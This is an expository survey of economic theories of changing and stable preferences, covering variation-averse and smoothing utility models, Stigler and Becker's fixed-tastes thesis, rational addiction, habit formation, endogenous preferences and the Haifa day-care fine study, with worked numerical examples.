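Consistent plans don't always imply stable tastes. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines consumers whose tastes change between periods, but who sometimes make the same plans as a person with one fixed utility function. In one such case, the fixed function is a sum of discounted utilities with a discount rate that isn't constant.

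### Disliking change from one period to the next

Gilboa's example has four periods, each with a high payoff H or a low payoff L. Someone who dislikes changes in payoff might be indifferent between (H, H, L, L) and (L, L, H, H), but prefer both to (H, L, H, L) and (L, H, L, H). No weighted sum can represent this ranking, because swapping the middle two payoffs makes (H, H, L, L) worse by adding two changes, but makes (L, H, L, H) better by removing two.

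Gilboa therefore requires separability only when the plans have the same utility just before and just after the stretch of periods that changes. Replacing that stretch then affects the variation of both plans equally. With some further axioms, this implies that the agent ranks paths by

Σw(t)u(t) + Σc(t)|u(t) − u(t−1)|

where w(t) is the weight of period *t* and c(t) is the weight of the change from the period before. The second sum starts with the second period. An agent with negative values of c(t) dislikes variation, and one with positive values likes it.

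The agent who subtracts every fall fits this formula. For three periods, her weights are ½, 1 and 1½, and she loses half a point for each unit of change in either direction. For example, the levels in (1, 3, 1.5) are worth 0.5 + 3 + 2.25 = 5.75. The changes total 3.5 units, and subtracting half of that, 1.75, leaves 4, as before. So someone who seems to mind only decline may equally well be described as disliking all change but giving later periods more weight.

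This model is not separable, but it is monotonic, meaning that more utility in one period, with the others unchanged, never makes a path worse. To ensure this, Gilboa requires each period's weight to be at least the sum of the absolute weights on the changes into and out of it. The agent who subtracts every fall only just satisfies this requirement. Raising the middle of (1, 1, 1) to 2 adds one point but creates a fall that subtracts one point, so she is indifferent.

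When an agent follows Gilboa's formula, only the most recent period can affect her ranking of what comes next, because the formula compares neighbouring periods. Loewenstein and Prelec's measure of uneven spread, by contrast, depends on the utility of every past period. Mononen proves that in a broader family of rules, which includes Gilboa's, only weighted sums satisfy history independence, so an agent whose rule isn't a weighted sum can't ignore the past entirely.

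### Utility smoothing

A different kind of concern for shape is compatible with ignoring the past. Wakai (2008), in *A Model of Utility Smoothing*, describes an agent who compares each period with the average utility still to come. If the future is better than the present, the difference is a gain; if it is worse, the difference is a loss. She discounts gains more than losses. In symbols, the value of a path from period *t* onwards is

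V(t) = u(t) + δ × [V(t+1) − u(t)]

where δ is smaller when the bracket is positive than when it is negative. She works backwards from the last period, whose value is simply its utility.

An agent who weighted three periods equally would use a factor of 2/3 in the first period and 1/2 in the second. Suppose instead that she uses 0.6 for gains and 0.75 for losses in the first period, and 0.4 for gains and 0.6 for losses in the second. The last two periods of (3, 0, 3) are then worth 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is a loss of 1.8 from the first period's 3, so the whole path is worth 3 − 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.65. She prefers steady utility, since the flat path (2, 2, 2) is worth 2, while the rising path (1, 2, 3) is worth 1.84 and the falling path (3, 2, 1) is worth 1.80.

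If she has to choose between (1, 3) and (3, 1.5) for the last two periods, she values them at 1.8 and 2.1, so she takes (3, 1.5) whatever the first period was like. This is also what she would have planned. The first period doesn't affect her choice because the formula reduces the future to a single number before comparing it with the present, and a higher number is always better.

Wakai's agent violates separability in only one direction, in that later periods can affect how she ranks earlier ones. With the factors above, she prefers (1, 3, 3) to (3, 1, 3), by 2.2 to 2.1, but when the last value is 1 instead of 3, she prefers (3, 1, 1) to (1, 3, 1), by 1.5 to 1.48. So an agent can care about the shape of her path, disregard past periods and still be time consistent.

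But this model doesn't fit everyone who dislikes decline. Wakai's agent minds a fall that is still ahead of her. Once it has happened, having been better off before doesn't affect her choices. A person who wants to avoid living below a level she once enjoyed has a different preference, and she has to remember that level.

Mononen shows that Wakai's formula is close to the only option for people who want to disregard the past. Suppose that shrinking the ups and downs of two paths towards the same steady level never reverses an agent's ranking of them. Together with history independence and some technical conditions, this implies a formula like Wakai's, except that the agent may also discount gains *less* than losses, in which case she likes variation. If her preferences also satisfy stationarity, the discount factors for gains and losses each stay constant over time.

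### When more utility makes a path worse

Someone might say that she would rather never have been rich than be rich and lose everything. If she means this literally, she violates monotonicity. *Modeling nonmonotone preferences* (Wakai, 2011) allows for such a person by making the dislike of volatility very strong. If the factor for losses in the earlier formula is 1.2, a path of (1, 1) is worth 1, but (3, 1) is worth only 3 − 1.2 × 2 = 0.6, so she would refuse the extra 2 units in the first period. Her ranking of paths still has no cycles, and under this formula she can still ignore the past without becoming inconsistent.

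When Wakai's agent decides how much to save, she never chooses consumption that declines throughout, but she may alternate between large and small amounts if this makes her utility vary only a little.

Shalev (1996), in *Loss Aversion in a Multi-Period Model*, drops monotonicity from Gilboa's model instead and gives rises and falls separate weights of any size. Shalev cites experiments in which Hsee and Abelson asked people about salaries and class rankings. Most preferred rising to a high level over having been there all along. In another experiment, by Kahneman and colleagues, people put their hands in painfully cold water and preferred a longer trial that ended with milder pain to a shorter one without the milder part.

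These results are consistent with a violation of monotonicity, but they don't establish one for momentary utility, which also includes feelings about progress and memories. People may choose the longer trial because they remember it as less painful. It is also harder to defend refusing a good year than accepting a slightly lower total for a better shape. The person who refuses gets less in one period and no more in any other, so her only possible reason is that she cares about the pattern itself.

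### Weddings and other memorable consumption

In *Memorable Consumption*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2016) begin with a couple who spend a quarter of their annual income on a wedding. This is puzzling if people want steady consumption, and more so if they judge later years against earlier ones. Gilboa et al. propose that the couple spend so much because they will enjoy the memories for years.

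In one model, past consumption leaves an agent with memories, which give her pleasure in every later period but gradually fade. If memories of a wedding give her 10 units of pleasure in the first year and the pleasure halves each year, she gets 5 in the second year and 2.5 in the third. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the whole series is worth about 18. Past consumption also sets the level she is used to, and only consumption well above that level creates memories.

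What she should do next depends on her customary level of spending but not on her stock of memories, which adds the same amount to her utility whichever option she chooses. Suppose she usually spends $100 on a special dinner, and a dinner is memorable only if it costs more than one and a half times the customary amount. A $200 dinner qualifies, but if her customary level then moves halfway to $200, it becomes $150, and the next memorable dinner has to cost more than $225.

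An agent who made her consumption memorable in every period would need to spend ever more. Gilboa and colleagues prove that if memorable consumption is worthwhile and the customary level adjusts, the best plan has infinitely many periods with memorable consumption and infinitely many without it. In a regular cycle, her spending on the memorable good drops after each peak and falls further as the next one approaches, because a low customary level is most useful just before a peak. She is following one plan throughout, though an observer might think that she keeps changing her mind about luxury.

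In this model, a period's utility can depend on more than what the agent consumes in that period, but total utility is still a sum with a constant discount factor. The model is compatible with the additive view because the pleasure of remembering counts toward utility in the period when the agent feels it. It explains why someone may want her *consumption* to fluctuate even if she has no preference about the shape of her utility.

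An earlier model by Strotz that included memories led to time inconsistency, but Gilboa and colleagues avoid the problem. Their agent applies the same rule at each date, taking account of her current memories and customary level, so she wants to carry out the rest of her original plan.

*Time for Memorable Consumption* (Minardi and Savochkin, 2019) also describes an agent whose tastes never change, though her memories do. In its example about saving, a person with more memories to enjoy consumes less today, but models of habit formation typically predict that people who consumed a lot in the past want more now. An observer who knows a person's past consumption may therefore be able to tell the effect of memory from that of habit.

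### Whether a rational agent should ignore the past

Nobody can change the past, so letting it affect a choice may seem irrational. Economists teach students to ignore sunk costs, meaning money they have already spent and can't recover. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive loses his evening as well as his money. The agent who takes (3, 1.5) because her first period was at 3 appears to make a similar mistake.

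But the filmgoer's choice to stay conflicts with his own ranking of whole evenings, since he would rather buy a ticket and leave than buy a ticket and stay. The agent's choice agrees with her ranking of whole paths, and she would do worse by that ranking if she ignored the first period. Her life has three periods, so it doesn't count against her that the remaining two, scored as a life of their own, get 3 when they could have had 4.

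She isn't trying to change the past either. Her first period was at 3, but she can still decide whether a fall comes after it. Minardi and Savochkin recall a similar case that the economist Mark Machina discussed. A mother has one treat and would normally be indifferent between giving it to her son and to her daughter. But if her son had a treat yesterday, she prefers to give today's to her daughter. Her choice depends on the past, yet it seems reasonable.

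A defender of the objection might reply that the mother responds to a present fact, which is that her son has already had a treat. But it is also a present fact about the agent that her last period was at 3. If describing the past this way makes the mother's choice rational, it makes the agent's rational too.

The objection is correct about much of the past. Someone who simply adds up utilities can ignore past utility because it adds the same amount to every option. The same is true of the stock of memories in Gilboa and colleagues' model. The past matters only when it affects some options more than others, as a first period with a utility of 3 does when one option begins at 1 and the other at 3.

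The objector therefore has to claim that a fall from 3 to 1 is not worth avoiding for its own sake, once the 1 already includes any disappointment. That may be true, but additive theorists were already arguing this, and the fact that the past can't be changed gives them no further support.

Counting the past has a practical drawback, since the agent has to know what it was. If she misremembers a first period at 3 as one at 1, she chooses (1, 3) and ends up with 5 instead of 6. Someone with Wakai's preferences can't make this mistake.

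## The case that basic preferences do not change

Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that whenever people's tastes seem to change, economists should look for stable preferences that explain the apparent change, as a single fixed ranking does for the wine drinker.

"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" takes its title from a Latin proverb meaning "there is no disputing about tastes". People usually take the proverb to mean that argument has to stop once a disagreement comes down to taste. George Stigler and Gary Becker, two economists at the University of Chicago, preferred to read it as a claim that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They wrote that people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

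They objected that a change in tastes can be used to explain any change in behavior. If people buy more umbrellas, an economist can say that they have come to like umbrellas more, and if they buy fewer, that they have come to like them less. An explanation based on prices or incomes can be shown to be wrong, because it makes predictions that can be checked, such as that people will buy less of something when it costs more.

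### How listening can grow while the taste for music stays fixed

Stigler and Becker assume that people want most of the things they buy only as a means to something else. A household combines its purchases with time and skill to produce basic goods, such as health, prestige or the appreciation of music. Its fundamental preferences are for these goods, and its preferences for concert tickets or recordings derive from them.

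In the music example, utility depends on music appreciation M and on everything else, Z:

U = U(M, Z)

Appreciation depends on the hours spent listening, t, and on musical skill, S:

M = M(t, S)

Skill in period *j* depends on the appreciation produced in earlier periods and on education, E:

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

More skill makes each hour of listening more productive. The function U never changes.

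Suppose a woman has 10 free hours a week. Her utility is 2√M plus the number of hours she has left for other things, and M is her skill multiplied by her hours of listening. Her skill starts at 1 and grows by one point for every year in which she listens at all. In the first year, one hour a week gives her 2 + 9 = 11, while two hours would give her only 2.83 + 8 = 10.83. Her best choices over three years are:

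| Year | Skill | Time needed per unit of appreciation | Hours of listening | Appreciation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 minutes | 1 | 1 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 minutes | 2 | 4 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 minutes | 3 | 9 | 6 + 7 = 13 |

She listens three times as much in the third year because the cost of appreciation has fallen for her, much as someone might eat more strawberries in June, when they are cheaper. Stigler and Becker call this cost a shadow price because it is not a market price. In their full model, listening more also builds more skill, so part of a young person's listening is an investment. The incentive to invest weakens with age because she has fewer years left to use the skill.

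When each unit of appreciation takes less listening time, she doesn't always listen more. If the first part of her utility were the logarithm of M, she would listen for one hour a week every year, even as her appreciation tripled. Her listening time grows only if her demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that when the time needed per unit falls, the amount she wants rises more than proportionally.

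### Heroin, habits, advertising and fashion

Exposure has the opposite effect with heroin, where the basic good is euphoria and past use makes each dose less effective. Suppose tolerance cuts the euphoria from a dose to a quarter, making euphoria four times as expensive, and the user responds by settling for half as much. He then needs twice as many doses. His use grows while his enjoyment shrinks, but his taste for euphoria has not changed. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin addiction results from a demand for euphoria that is insensitive to price, whereas most people think addiction makes demand insensitive.

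They explain habits by the cost of making decisions. A shopper who has found a cheap supplier can keep using it until its price advantage has worn off. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the price she pays rises by a fraction *a* with each purchase, she should make about √(2C/*a*p) purchases per search. With a search cost of $5, a price of $10 and an increase of 1 percent per purchase, she should search on every tenth purchase. Someone who saw only the other nine might think she was buying out of habit. Similarly, older people may keep to traditional ways when the world changes, even if they are as open-minded as the young, because their skills suit the old conditions and they have little time to benefit from new skills.

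In Stigler and Becker's account, advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them. If an advertisement persuades a buyer that a $100 necklace will bring her 5 units of prestige instead of 4, the price of a unit falls from $25 to $20, whether or not she is right. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker's model can explain why the buyer now seeks prestige from a necklace rather than a car. But it takes the desire for prestige as given, so it could not explain advertising that made people care more about prestige in general.

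Fashion is a better example, because styles change while people's desire for social distinction stays the same. Distinction is scarce, so when some people gain it with a new style of coat, others lose it and must buy the coat to get back to where they were. This explains why fashions concentrate on visible things that wear out quickly, such as clothes, and not on hidden parts such as car pistons.

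### Rational addiction

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy 1988) extended the account of heroin into a model in which a person plans consumption over a lifetime. Utility at each moment depends on current consumption of the addictive good and of everything else, and on a gradually fading stock built up by past consumption of the addictive good. As in the model of memorable consumption, total utility is a discounted sum of each period's utility once that utility includes the effects of the stock.

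For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers utility and may lower earnings. A rational smoker therefore counts the future damage as part of the price. If a pack costs $8 and she values the future harm at $5, its full price is $13. But a larger stock can also make the next cigarette more valuable to her. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later, which happens when this increase in value outweighs the rise in the full price.

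When the effect is strong enough, consumption falls to zero if the stock starts below a critical level and rises towards a high, steady level if it starts above. So most people smoke either a lot or not at all. A temporary shock can also change consumption permanently. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may build up a stock above the critical level and stay addicted at home, although Becker and Murphy note that most Vietnam veterans gave up drugs after they returned.

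As evidence that addicts look ahead, they point to the response to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. According to an estimate they cite, the report had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent eleven years later. The model also implies that smokers will cut down before an expected price rise, because smoking less later gives them less reason to keep up the habit now. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* shows that earlier statistical support for this prediction was fragile. But a better test used cigarette taxes that American states had passed and not yet brought into force. It found that people smoked less once a tax rise was on its way.

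This is good evidence of foresight but much weaker evidence of stable tastes, because a smoker who expected cigarettes to change her tastes would have the same reason to cut down early.

Critics also say the model implies that addicts are content with their lives, when many are plainly miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something terrible has happened to them, and would be even unhappier without the drug. Jacobs's survey *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (*Review of Economics*, 2016) reports a further reply from Becker in 1992: an addict may have lost a reasonable gamble, taken without knowing how strongly the next dose would hook him.

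Both replies explain unhappiness, but critics had also pointed to addicts who ask a hospital to help them stop. Becker and Murphy's model can explain some of this too, because it lets people spend money to make the stock fade faster, and going to a clinic may be one way to do that. The model less easily explains why an addict would pay to be locked in, because someone carrying out a single consistent plan gains nothing just from losing the option to abandon it.

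### A rule for economists or a fact about people

Stigler and Becker defend their position mostly as advice to explain behaviour as if tastes were fixed. They say that economists should choose between the two views of taste by asking which yields more useful results. They also call their hypothesis trivial in one sense, since it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. Such advice can be good even if the assumption behind it is false, just as a doctor who rules out every physical illness before blaming stress will help many patients, although some of them are suffering from stress.

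The advice to assume that basic preferences are stable has worked well for studying fashion and the conservatism of the old. Differences in taste had seemed an obvious answer in both cases, but further explanations turned up. However, one of the original arguments for the assumption has weakened. Becker and Robert Michael said in 1973 that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so a model that let them change could fit anything. Jacobs considers this argument indefensible now, because economists have since developed structured models of habit, status and social influence.

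The factual claim that people's fundamental preferences stay the same needs its own evidence, such as measurements of the same people's patience and attitudes to risk many years apart. Useful explanations that assume stable preferences are some evidence, but Stigler and Becker picked the cases, and they admit that anyone could list a dozen phenomena their approach can't yet explain.

The factual claim also has two parts, that a person's tastes are stable and that they resemble other people's, and the first could be true without the second. In 1977 Stigler and Becker wrote that assuming differences in taste had never helped explain any significant behaviour, and that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply a discount rate of zero. But in 1988 Becker and Murphy used differences in how heavily people discount the future to explain why some are more prone to harmful addictions than others.

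A person whose discount factor stays constant is time consistent, so her preferences between dated plans don't change. Stigler and Becker were therefore wrong to think that a discounter's taste for consumption in 1984 must keep growing as 1984 approaches.

### Whether new beliefs can explain every change

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examines the claim that fixed and universal tastes provide a general framework for explaining behaviour. He compares three models that differ in how much they allow to change.

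The commuter from the first section illustrates them. Suppose she isn't sure whether the new timetable has started, and thinks it equally likely that it has or hasn't. The train is punctual 90 percent of the time under the new timetable and 60 percent under the old one. The train's expected utility is then 7.5 and the bus's is 8, so she takes the bus.

In the classical conditioning model, only information changes her preference, as when she learns that the timetable has started and switches to the train. In the Jeffrey conditioning model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, her prior beliefs can also shift when she learns nothing for certain. A muffled announcement might leave her 80 percent confident that the timetable has started, which gives the train an expected value of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4. In generalised conditioning, her fundamental desires can change as well. She might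 come to care about quiet and value the quiet train one point more, which would raise it to 8.5 and lead her to switch without changing any belief about trains.

A defender of fixed tastes can try to describe this last change as one of belief too. Perhaps she always wanted comfort and has only now discovered how much noise disturbs her. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2011) note that standard models of rational choice treat all preference change as the result of learning. By positing enough hidden beliefs and describing the options finely enough, the defender can nearly always explain a change this way after the event. But Dietrich and List have since argued that such explanations require attributing to people beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of things. Bradley suspects that these hidden beliefs may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

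Redescription also has difficulty explaining changes that people foresee. If an agent handles evidence properly, her present estimate of an option equals the average of the estimates she might reach after learning more, weighted by their probabilities. So if she were certain that further news would make her rate the train above the bus, she would already rate it higher. But a fifteen-year-old girl might be sure that at thirty she will want to have a child, and still hope not to have one at that age. Information she has yet to receive can't explain this. Nor can her future income or skill with toddlers, because if her fundamental preferences were fixed and she foresaw those circumstances, she would already want to have a child at thirty. A defender of redescription has to say that she isn't sure or that she is reasoning badly. Either may be true of a particular girl, but it is hard to believe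 that one or the other is true of everyone who has expected to want something different later.

In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement, in which people make up their minds about what they want. He rejects the view that such changes follow mechanically from intrinsic desires and new information.

### Skill or taste

The woman who learned to love music had a utility of 2√M plus her remaining hours, where M is her skill times her hours of listening. An economist who did not know about musical skill could write the same utility as a weight times the square root of her hours of listening, plus her remaining hours. His weight would rise from 2 to 2.83 to 3.46 over the three years. He would predict the same amount of listening, but he would call the rising weight a change in taste.

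Tyler Cowen made this objection in a 1989 critique that asked whether tastes are constant and identical. In a passage Jacobs quotes, Cowen grants that it is somewhat arbitrary to say that tastes have changed, but adds that it may be just as arbitrary to say that listening has changed how well music produces relaxation. He sees no radical difference between the two. Jacobs also quotes Joel Sobel's complaint that the modeller can choose skill levels, production functions and even the basic goods at will. Jacobs concludes that the approach in its pure form is practically irrefutable, and so no improvement on saying that preferences change arbitrarily.

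This objection weakens the claim that everyone's tastes are alike more than the claim that tastes are stable. Suppose two sisters had the same schooling and heard the same records, but one loves opera and the other can't bear it. Stigler and Becker must say that the sisters differ in skill. Unless someone can measure that difference independently, it is only a difference in taste under another name. Stigler and Becker concede that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

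They can answer that practice, schooling and age are observable evidence of skill, and that the model links them to behaviour. But an economist who thinks tastes change can use the same evidence, by assuming that each hour of listening strengthens the taste by a certain amount. According to Jacobs, Frans Spinnewyn proved in 1981 that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model in which forward-looking people form habits, which many economists would describe as a change in taste. In either case, the rule connecting exposure with later choices explains the behaviour, whether the economist calls what exposure changes "skill" or "taste".

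Assuming stable tastes is also not enough to determine what to predict. Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have little effect on how much addicts use. Becker and Murphy found that a lasting price rise tends to have a larger long-run effect the more addictive the good is. Both results can be true, since the later one describes the effect after the stock has had years to adjust, but neither follows from stable tastes alone.

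Still, the difference between skill and taste isn't always just a matter of wording. Suppose that in her first year the woman is offered a pill that would immediately make her listen as much as she would in her third. If the pill gives her skill, her weekly utility rises from 11 to 13, and she should be willing to give up to two hours a week for it. If it only strengthens her taste, she will listen for three hours, which by her present taste is worth 2√3 + 7 = 10.46, less than the 11 she has now, so she has a reason to refuse. Whether she should want the pill therefore depends on which description is correct, even though both imply the same amount of listening each year.

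Real people face similar offers when they decide whether to take a music course or try heroin. Someone who pays for the course probably expects to get better at something she already values, as Stigler and Becker suppose. Someone who refuses a free first dose of heroin because she doesn't want to come to crave it may fear a change in her tastes, though Becker and Murphy could say that she fears only the damage. Her refusal is consistent with both explanations, but if she also refused a drug that she knew would do no harm except make her want more of it, that would be evidence against Becker and Murphy's.

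### The reply Frank Knight might have given

Frank Knight, one of the founders of the Chicago tradition in economics, died five years before Stigler and Becker's article came out. In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Emmett (2006) drew on Knight's essays and letters to write the reply Knight might have given. The title drops the "non" from the proverb, as Knight had done in a 1934 letter to the economist Lionel Robbins. In that letter, Knight held that only judgements of value can be discussed, and that even a disagreement about a fact is really about how to evaluate the evidence.

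Knight accepted that a science needs a subject that will "stay put", and that economics had always treated desires as stable enough to count as causes. But he thought that if life consisted only of satisfying given desires, economics would cover all of it and ethics would have no separate subject. He believed people also create values and argue about what is worth wanting. He also thought a person's reaction to anything depends heavily on her history, which makes each adult too individual to classify accurately. Stigler and Becker agree that history is important, but they reduce it to a stock of skill.

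An economist who wants to predict cigarette sales can reasonably ignore most questions about whether discussion changes what people fundamentally want. But if it does, tastes are less stable than Stigler and Becker claimed when they compared them to the Rocky Mountains. Suppose a man gives up meat after a long argument with a friend. He may have learned how farms treat animals, in which case he already cared about cruelty. But if he knew the facts already and the argument persuaded him to care about them, Stigler and Becker would have to find some price, skill or belief that had changed, and it isn't obvious what it would be.

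## The case that choices, habits and institutions change preferences

The man who gave up meat after an argument may have come to care about something new. Preferences are *endogenous* if the choices, experiences or institutions that a model is meant to explain also change what people want. Many economists think preferences change whenever people get used to a way of living, and that markets and laws can change the preferences of whole populations.

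### Habit formation

Around 1970, the economists Robert Pollak and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker developed models in which past consumption affects what people want now. In a simple version, a woman's utility in year *t* is

u(t) = log(c(t) − 0.5c(t−1))

Here c(t) is this year's consumption, c(t−1) is last year's, and log is the natural logarithm. If she consumed 2 last year, consuming 4 this year gives her log(4 − 1) = log 3, or about 1.1. If she consumed 6 last year, the same 4 units give her log(4 − 3) = log 1, which is 0.

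One could say that a year of high consumption changed her tastes, so that she now needs more to be equally content. One could also say that she has always ranked whole paths of consumption by the sum of these yearly utilities, and only her past is different. The second description would be history dependence, and it resembles Stigler and Becker's account of music, with accumulated habit in place of accumulated skill.

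Her choices in the second year are consistent with both readings. Suppose an economist adds log 3 to her utility in any year that follows a year at 6. Consuming 4 is then worth the same after 6 as after 2, but her choices that year don't change, because every option gains the same amount.

Choices she makes before the habit forms are more informative. Suppose she consumed 2 units last year and has 10.5 to divide between this year and next. If she foresees the habit, she does best by consuming 4 now and 6.5 next year, for a total utility of 2.60. If she assumes her present tastes will last, she consumes 5.25 each year, as someone with no habit would, and her total utility is 2.41. So an observer can sometimes tell whether she looks ahead. But she might plan the same way whether she sees the habit as part of one fixed ranking or as a change in taste that she wants to spare her later self. The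 same ambiguity applies to the smokers who cut down before a tax rise.

The readings differ when she disagrees with her later self. If she has one fixed ranking of paths, she already agrees with whatever she would want after years of luxury. Suppose instead she hopes that she would still give away half her income after those years, but when the time comes she no longer wants to, despite having learned nothing new. She then ranks the same paths differently on the two dates, which no fixed ranking allows. Even this doesn't prove that her tastes have changed, since impatience can also make people abandon their plans.

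*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) points out a further difficulty in using past choices as evidence, which is that they both reveal and alter a person's preferences. If people who bought jazz records last year buy more this year, the first records may have given them a taste for jazz, or they may have had that taste already. Giving records to people at random would separate these explanations. The paper also shows that preferences that respond to past choices can produce patterns of behaviour that would not arise if preferences changed only for outside reasons. Such patterns would be evidence that choices have lasting effects, though Stigler and Becker could still describe the effect as a gain in skill rather than a change in preferences.

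Biology sometimes makes it more plausible that preferences themselves have changed. Heroin acts on the nervous system, on which all wants depend, so it could well change what a user wants as well as how much euphoria she gets from a dose. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that finding a cheap supplier changes a shopper's fundamental preferences.

### Markets and other institutions

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, extended the argument from private habits to economic institutions. He reviewed evidence from experiments, anthropology, psychology and history, and concluded that these institutions influence people's tastes, values and psychological dispositions, and how they see their choices. People spend much of their lives working, buying and selling, and they learn from what these activities reward, so markets may change people's wants as well as satisfy them.

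This is a problem for the standard way of comparing institutions, which is to judge how well each one satisfies a given set of preferences. Suppose a town replaces volunteer firefighters with paid ones. An economist can compare the costs and response times, but the change may also affect how much the townspeople care about helping each other. An evaluation that holds their preferences fixed omits this effect.

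Attitudes to risk may depend on institutions too. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, Palacios-Huerta and Santos (2004) built a model in which people's willingness to take risks depends on how much market risk they have faced. In the experiments in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) found that people were less socially minded in more anonymous settings, that competition encouraged opportunistic behaviour, and that the market itself also made participants less concerned about other people. These findings are not enough to establish Bowles's argument, however, because people who act selfishly in a market may become generous again when they leave it.

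### A fine for late parents

The best-known field study in this debate is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. The contract specified no consequence for lateness.

For four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, picked at random, posted a notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than a babysitter charged for an hour. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the teachers who stayed late got none of the money. At the start of week 17, the centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

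| Weeks | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine in force) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–12 (fine in force) | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| 13–16 (fine in force) | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Average lateness per centre more than doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended, while it changed little in the other centres. Standard theory predicts that people will do less of something when its price rises, so the result looks like a change in preferences.

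Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation in which nobody's preferences change. At first, parents didn't know what the manager would do if they were late too often. She might have expelled the child. When she introduced a small fine, they concluded that she was lenient and that this was the worst she would do. They tested her by coming later and later, and nothing else happened. Cancelling the fine gave them no reason to think she had become stricter.

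Their other explanation is about social norms. Parents may have seen the waiting teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned her help into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. This explains the increase in lateness, but to explain why it stayed high, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". As support, they mention a separate experiment in which people answering 50 IQ test questions did worse when promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer than when nobody mentioned payment for answers.

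Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't rule out either explanation. Even the second doesn't require a change in *fundamental* preference, because a parent may always have wanted to avoid exploiting kindness but stopped seeing the teacher's work as kindness. It would help to know how the same parents behaved at another centre with no fine. They should be punctual there if they had only learned that one manager was lenient, but late if they had stopped caring about keeping teachers waiting.

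Other evidence suggests that fines don't usually have this effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and told them about the trouble lateness caused staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude children in extreme cases. The threat of exclusion fits the explanation based on beliefs, and the appeal to parents' consideration for staff fits the one based on norms. In an online survey about an imagined day-care centre, respondents said they would be late less often when there was a fine, and about as often as before once it ended.

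The Haifa study shows that a small penalty can increase the behavior it was meant to discourage, and that its effects can continue after the penalty is removed. It is weaker evidence for Bowles's broader claim that institutions change what people value.

### Short-run and long-run demand

If tastes do depend on past consumption, economists have to be careful about how they measure demand. Suppose a man spends 12 a year on wine and other goods, each at a price of 1. His utility is

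log(w(t) − 0.5w(t−1)) + log(z(t))

where w is wine and z is everything else. He doesn't look ahead, so each year he buys half of last year's wine as a necessity and splits the rest of his money equally between more wine and other goods. If he is used to 8 units of wine, he buys 4 as a necessity and 4 more, which leaves 4 for everything else. His consumption therefore stays the same from year to year.

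Now the price of wine doubles. The 4 units he thinks he needs cost 8, and he spends half of the remaining 4 on 1 more, so he drinks 5. The next year he needs only 2.5 units and drinks 4.25, and his consumption gradually settles at 4. An economist who looked only at the first year would underestimate the effect of the price rise by a quarter.

This is consistent with standard economics, provided the economist knows how past drinking affects what the man buys. But it means that a demand curve applies only to a particular date.

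### Which preferences should measure welfare

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that neoclassical economics assumes stable preferences and judges outcomes by how well they satisfy those preferences. This standard can give conflicting answers when a policy changes what people want. Suppose the wine drinker could live permanently with 8 units of wine and 4 of other goods, or with 5 of wine and 10 of other goods. Ranking by the sum of two logarithms is the same as ranking by the product of the quantities inside them.

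| Way of life | When he is used to 8 units of wine | When he is used to 5 units of wine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 wine, 4 other goods | (8 − 4) × 4 = 16 | (8 − 2.5) × 4 = 22 |
| 5 wine, 10 other goods | (5 − 4) × 10 = 10 | (5 − 2.5) × 10 = 25 |

If a person prefers whichever of two ways of life he is used to, a policy that moves him from one to the other, in either direction, will go against his wishes at first and have his support later. A government that waits to see whether people are happy with a reform may therefore be measuring only how well they have adapted to it.

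Von Weizsäcker suggested looking at where a series of small changes could lead if people had time to get used to each one and welcomed each in turn. In this example, such a series can take the man from 5 units of wine to 8, but not from 8 to 5, because once his habits have adjusted, he welcomes a small change only if it raises w × w × z. That product is 250 with 5 units of wine and 256 with 8. By this method the life with more wine is slightly better, although a man used to 5 units would refuse to switch all at once. Pollak objected that such a function describes long-run demand and doesn't measure welfare. He seems right, since a new way of life isn't necessarily better for someone just because they could be led to it in small steps.

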